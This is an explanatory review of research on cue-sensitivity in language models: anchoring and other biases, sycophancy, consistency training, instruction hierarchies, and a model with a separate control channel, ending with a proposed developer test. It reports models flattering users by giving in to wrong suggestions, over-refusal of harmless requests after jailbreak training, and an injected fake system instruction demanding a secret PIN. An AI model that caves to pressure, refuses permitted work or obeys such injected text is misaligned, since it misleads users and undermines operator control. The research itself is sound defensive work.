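Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can correct. Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested whether longer reasoning does the same for models. Kraishan gave seven models from four families 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a cue, and the models answered on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Kraishan limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and collected 12,350 answers.

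The amount of reasoning the models did often failed to match the limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit above zero and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens regardless of the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded theirs. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the number of tokens each model actually used.

No model's bias reliably shrank as the model used more tokens. The shifts caused by cues, measured by size and not direction, were slightly larger in the reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. The difference was 0.031 on a scale where 1 is the full range of answers, and it was not statistically significant.

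Apart from anchoring, the biases mostly ran opposite to people's, but a reversed bias is not always a mistake. The loss-aversion questions had the largest average reversal, and Kraishan notes that someone who chose the options with the best average payoff would produce the same pattern. The bias scores may therefore count some sound choices as bias, which weakens the case against reasoning.

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models resist framing, but they tested gambles with answers a model could calculate, whereas Kraishan tested management decisions that required judgment. Scoring also matters, because a test that checks only for shifts in the same direction as people's will count an opposite shift, like the one Kraishan found for framing, as resistance.

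Kraishan's results also cover fairly short reasoning, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens per question. In the basket game, where a player can work out which basket is likely to be best, more reasoning did make GPT-5 less likely to accept the default, but it cost over 100 times as much.

### Prompts and steering

Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the anchoring questions before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but with so few questions the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The reduction was also small, at 0.015 from an average of 0.163. On an 11-point scale, the anchor would move the answer by about 1.5 points instead of 1.6. The study did not include useful numbers, so it can't show whether restating numbers would also reduce the influence of a good forecast.

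People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several and averaging them. In a study completed in November 2026, Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights summing to 1, then took the weighted average. With random anchors, this helped Qwen3-8B, which had nearly copied the anchor, by lowering its anchoring index from about 0.95 to 0.34. But it made gpt-oss-120b, which had nearly ignored the anchor, more sensitive to it, raising its index from 0.04 to 0.20.

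Jhang also tested a good cue, a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Asking for five estimates reduced the advice's influence on gpt-oss-120b and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the advice still had a clear effect. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, the five-estimate format raised its average error by 10.7 percentage points. The right answer is close to 100%, and since no estimate can exceed 100%, spreading out five of them may have pulled the average down.

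In a follow-up, asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself seems to have caused the increase.

In the CogBias experiments, Huang and colleagues tested warnings that raised a score for ignoring the order of the options by 40.5 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered accuracy on judgment questions by 4.4 points.

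Steering the models' internal activity reduced all four families of bias by 26% to 32%. It hardly affected Llama-3.3-70B's general abilities, but steering Qwen2.5-72B against judgment biases lowered its average score across 25 benchmarks by 19 points. Much of the reduction in bias may have come from disrupting the models generally.

A model can resist bad cues more easily when it can check them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 school-level maths problems, each with a wrong hint in one version and a valid hint in another. Under four common self-correction methods, the model followed 8% to 11% of the wrong hints and accepted all the valid ones. The study's own method, which examines the reasoning process as well as the outcome, eliminated the wrong answers caused by hints and still accepted 88% of the valid hints. Rejecting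 the other 12% did little harm because the model could solve the problems itself, but it could not check a user's report that a train is late in the same way.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the simpler one, the model answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The researchers then add a cue, such as a user's preference for the answer 5, and train the model to give its original answer. In the other, they train the model's internal activity to match on the text that both prompts share.

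After training with either version, Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion about 80% of the time, up from 68%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already avoided 86% of wrong suggestions, improved to 89% with the simpler version and barely changed with the other.

Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The simpler version cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance from 68% to 3% on one set of harmful requests. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests in a set that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98% to 73%. The researchers expect adding harmless examples to the training to fix this, but warn that models could learn to ignore too much.

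Their sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so it could not show whether the models had also stopped accepting correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using four forms of consistency training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint naming either the correct option or a different wrong one.

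Before training, the models followed correct hints and wrong hints each on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the two rates fell by about the same amount. The drop for correct hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

The training data partly explain this result. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints, or 20%, named the correct option. With four options, even a randomly chosen hint would be right 25% of the time, so it made sense for a model to learn to ignore the hints. Correct and wrong hints also had the same wording, so a model could distinguish them only by using what it had already learned. A document or an argument would contain more for a model to evaluate, but the experiment included neither.

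Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training more selective by using target answers that depended on whether the hint was right. This mostly weakened the remedy, so correct and wrong hints both kept more of their influence.

The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. The training hints always came before the question. In Llama, one method removed 82% of the harmful effect of hints placed before the answer options but only 17% for hints placed after them, although hints in both positions had about equally strong effects before training. Training with hints in several positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

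Consistency training can also strengthen an existing fault, because it uses the model's own answers as training targets. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that were already sycophantic, and they became more sycophantic.

### Training with good cues too

Training that gives a perfect score for ignoring every cue doesn't teach a model which cues to trust. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how models changed their answers in response to both pressure and evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence. The researchers trained four small open models on pairs of better and worse responses.

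Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less likely to correct its mistakes, but not always. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to resist pressure, it gave in 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often after reading the evidence. On questions about obscure people and works, it gave in 42 points less often and corrected its mistakes 10 points more often.

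Training on both behaviours together largely solved the fact-checking problem. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 26 percentage points less often, and its use of evidence improved slightly. Across the four models and four datasets, joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 model-dataset combinations. It worked least well for Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in even before training.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on two-option questions with a cue such as "90% of people choose A". The cue was right half the time, so it carried no information. The model earned a reward for correct answers and a bonus for resisting a wrong cue, and lost points for following one. It also lost points for answering wrongly when the cue was right, which discouraged it from simply choosing against the cue.

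After training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70% to 83%, and the model still did well when the cue was right. Results on a smaller validation set suggest that much of this gain came from solving the problems better, rather than from handling cues better. Accuracy without any cue also rose on that set, from 66% to 81%. A wrong claim about what most people chose lowered accuracy by 3 points before training and by 12 points afterwards. A correct claim raised it by 5 points before training and lowered it by 2.5 afterwards. With only 246 questions, these differences are rough.

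Even if the method worked perfectly, it would teach a model to ignore what most people think. That is right when the majority is no more accurate than chance, as it was in training, but wrong when the majority is well informed. Training could instead include sources of different reliability, so the model has to learn how much weight to give each.

### Training on the order of instructions

Instruction-priority training teaches a model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. The model should follow instructions from both levels unless they conflict, in which case it should follow the higher-level one.

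Training on compatible cases as well as conflicting ones prevents a model from learning to ignore users altogether. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that uses both. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the model being trained had to work out whether there was a conflict before carrying out the task.

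Attackers can try to disguise the source of an instruction. In an example from the training dataset *IH-Challenge* (2026), the attacker demands a secret PIN in a block of text presented as a system instruction with a priority of 1,000. Labelling each message by its source helps, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods use only a few fixed labels, while a single message can contain several instructions. Even a model trained to follow a priority ranking can give too much weight to a lower-priority request, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

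This training also does little about cues that are not instructions, such as a random number or a preselected option.

### A separate channel for control

Castillo and colleagues changed the model's structure. Their Mancelle-3B, described in November 2026, has one input for ordinary text and another for signals that control what it writes. The part that generates text can read these signals but can't change them, so nothing a user types can overwrite them directly.

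To teach the model to use this channel, the researchers divided its training documents into segments and used another model's internal activity to label each segment with features from a list of 844. Mancelle-3B was given a segment's features while predicting it. The researchers also spliced documents together, which made the preceding text a less reliable guide and the control signals more useful. An operator can later steer the model by setting the features or by describing the desired content in a sentence.

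The researchers steered Mancelle-3B and similar-sized models to include particular concepts in their replies, then added text designed to remove those concepts. After one automated attack, Mancelle-3B kept 88% to 92% of the steering effect, depending on how they steered it. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, steered with ordinary prompts, kept 26% and 19%.

Training accounts for part of this difference. Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary model that the researchers trained to follow steering prompts, kept 85%. But a stronger attack, which used reinforcement learning to train another model to remove the concepts, defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in Pythia and at most 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B. A 400-million-parameter version of Mancelle also resisted attacks better than an ordinary model with the same data and training recipe, which is good evidence that the separate channel itself helps.

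Without an attack, Mancelle-3B could be steered about as strongly as the prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 models, but its replies were worse. It scored 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B and about 25% for guessing. The researchers trained it on far less text than was used for Qwen, and repeated that text nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would cost about half as much as the main training run. Nobody has shown that the method works in a large model.

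Attacks that write directly into the model's internal activity can still remove much of the steering. When no operator sets the control signals, the model predicts them from its own text, so a skilled attacker might be able to influence them indirectly.

The experiments measured whether steering survived but didn't test whether the model still accepted good reasons to change its answer. A user's reasonable request to drop a topic would count as an attack. The separate channel protects the operator's settings, but anchors and opinions still reach the model as ordinary text, and the channel doesn't teach the model how to weigh evidence.

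### A test that developers could run

Developers can check for both oversensitivity and stubbornness by giving the model a bad cue and a good cue of the same general kind. The table lists some possible pairs.

| Type of cue | Bad cue | Good cue |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim | "I think it's B", when B is wrong | A reference note supporting the right answer |
| Number | The output of a random-number generator | A recent measurement of the same quantity |
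| Default | An option preselected at random | An option chosen by an adviser who knows the user's needs |
| Wording | The same outcomes described as losses | A real change in the outcomes |
| Author's identity | A different name on the same essay | A factual error added to the essay |

The test could then follow these steps:

1. Write new questions and record the model's answers without any cue. Include enough questions that it gets right and enough that it gets wrong.
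2. Write several versions of each cue and place them both before and after the question. Add a control version with neutral text of similar length.
3. Run every version many times before and after applying the remedy, and record how many reasoning tokens the model uses.
4. Score the answer the model actually writes. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token pointed to a different answer on up to a fifth of prompts.
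5. Report how often bad cues overturn right answers and how often good cues correct wrong ones. Report accuracy without cues as well, so that a general improvement doesn't look like better handling of cues.

In a made-up example, bad cues overturn 40% of a model's right answers and good cues correct 70% of its wrong ones. Remedy A lowers these rates to 15% and 68%, and remedy B lowers them to 5% and 30%. B would score better on a test that used only bad cues, but it makes the model much worse at accepting corrections.

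Gupta and colleagues count a remedy as selective if it reduces the harmful effect by at least 5 points and the helpful effect by no more than half as much. Remedy A passes because it reduces the harmful effect by 25 points and the helpful effect by only 2. Remedy B fails because it reduces the harmful effect by 35 points and the helpful effect by 40. The rule is fairly lenient, since A would still pass if it reduced the helpful effect by 12 points. A developer of a medical assistant might want a stricter limit.

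Comparing models with people is most useful for defaults, uncertain estimates and moral questions, where it is hard to say exactly how far a cue should move the answer. The people should see the same new questions and the same versions of each cue as the model. The comparison matters less when the right response is clear. For example, a model should use a reliable reference note even if half of the participants ignored it.
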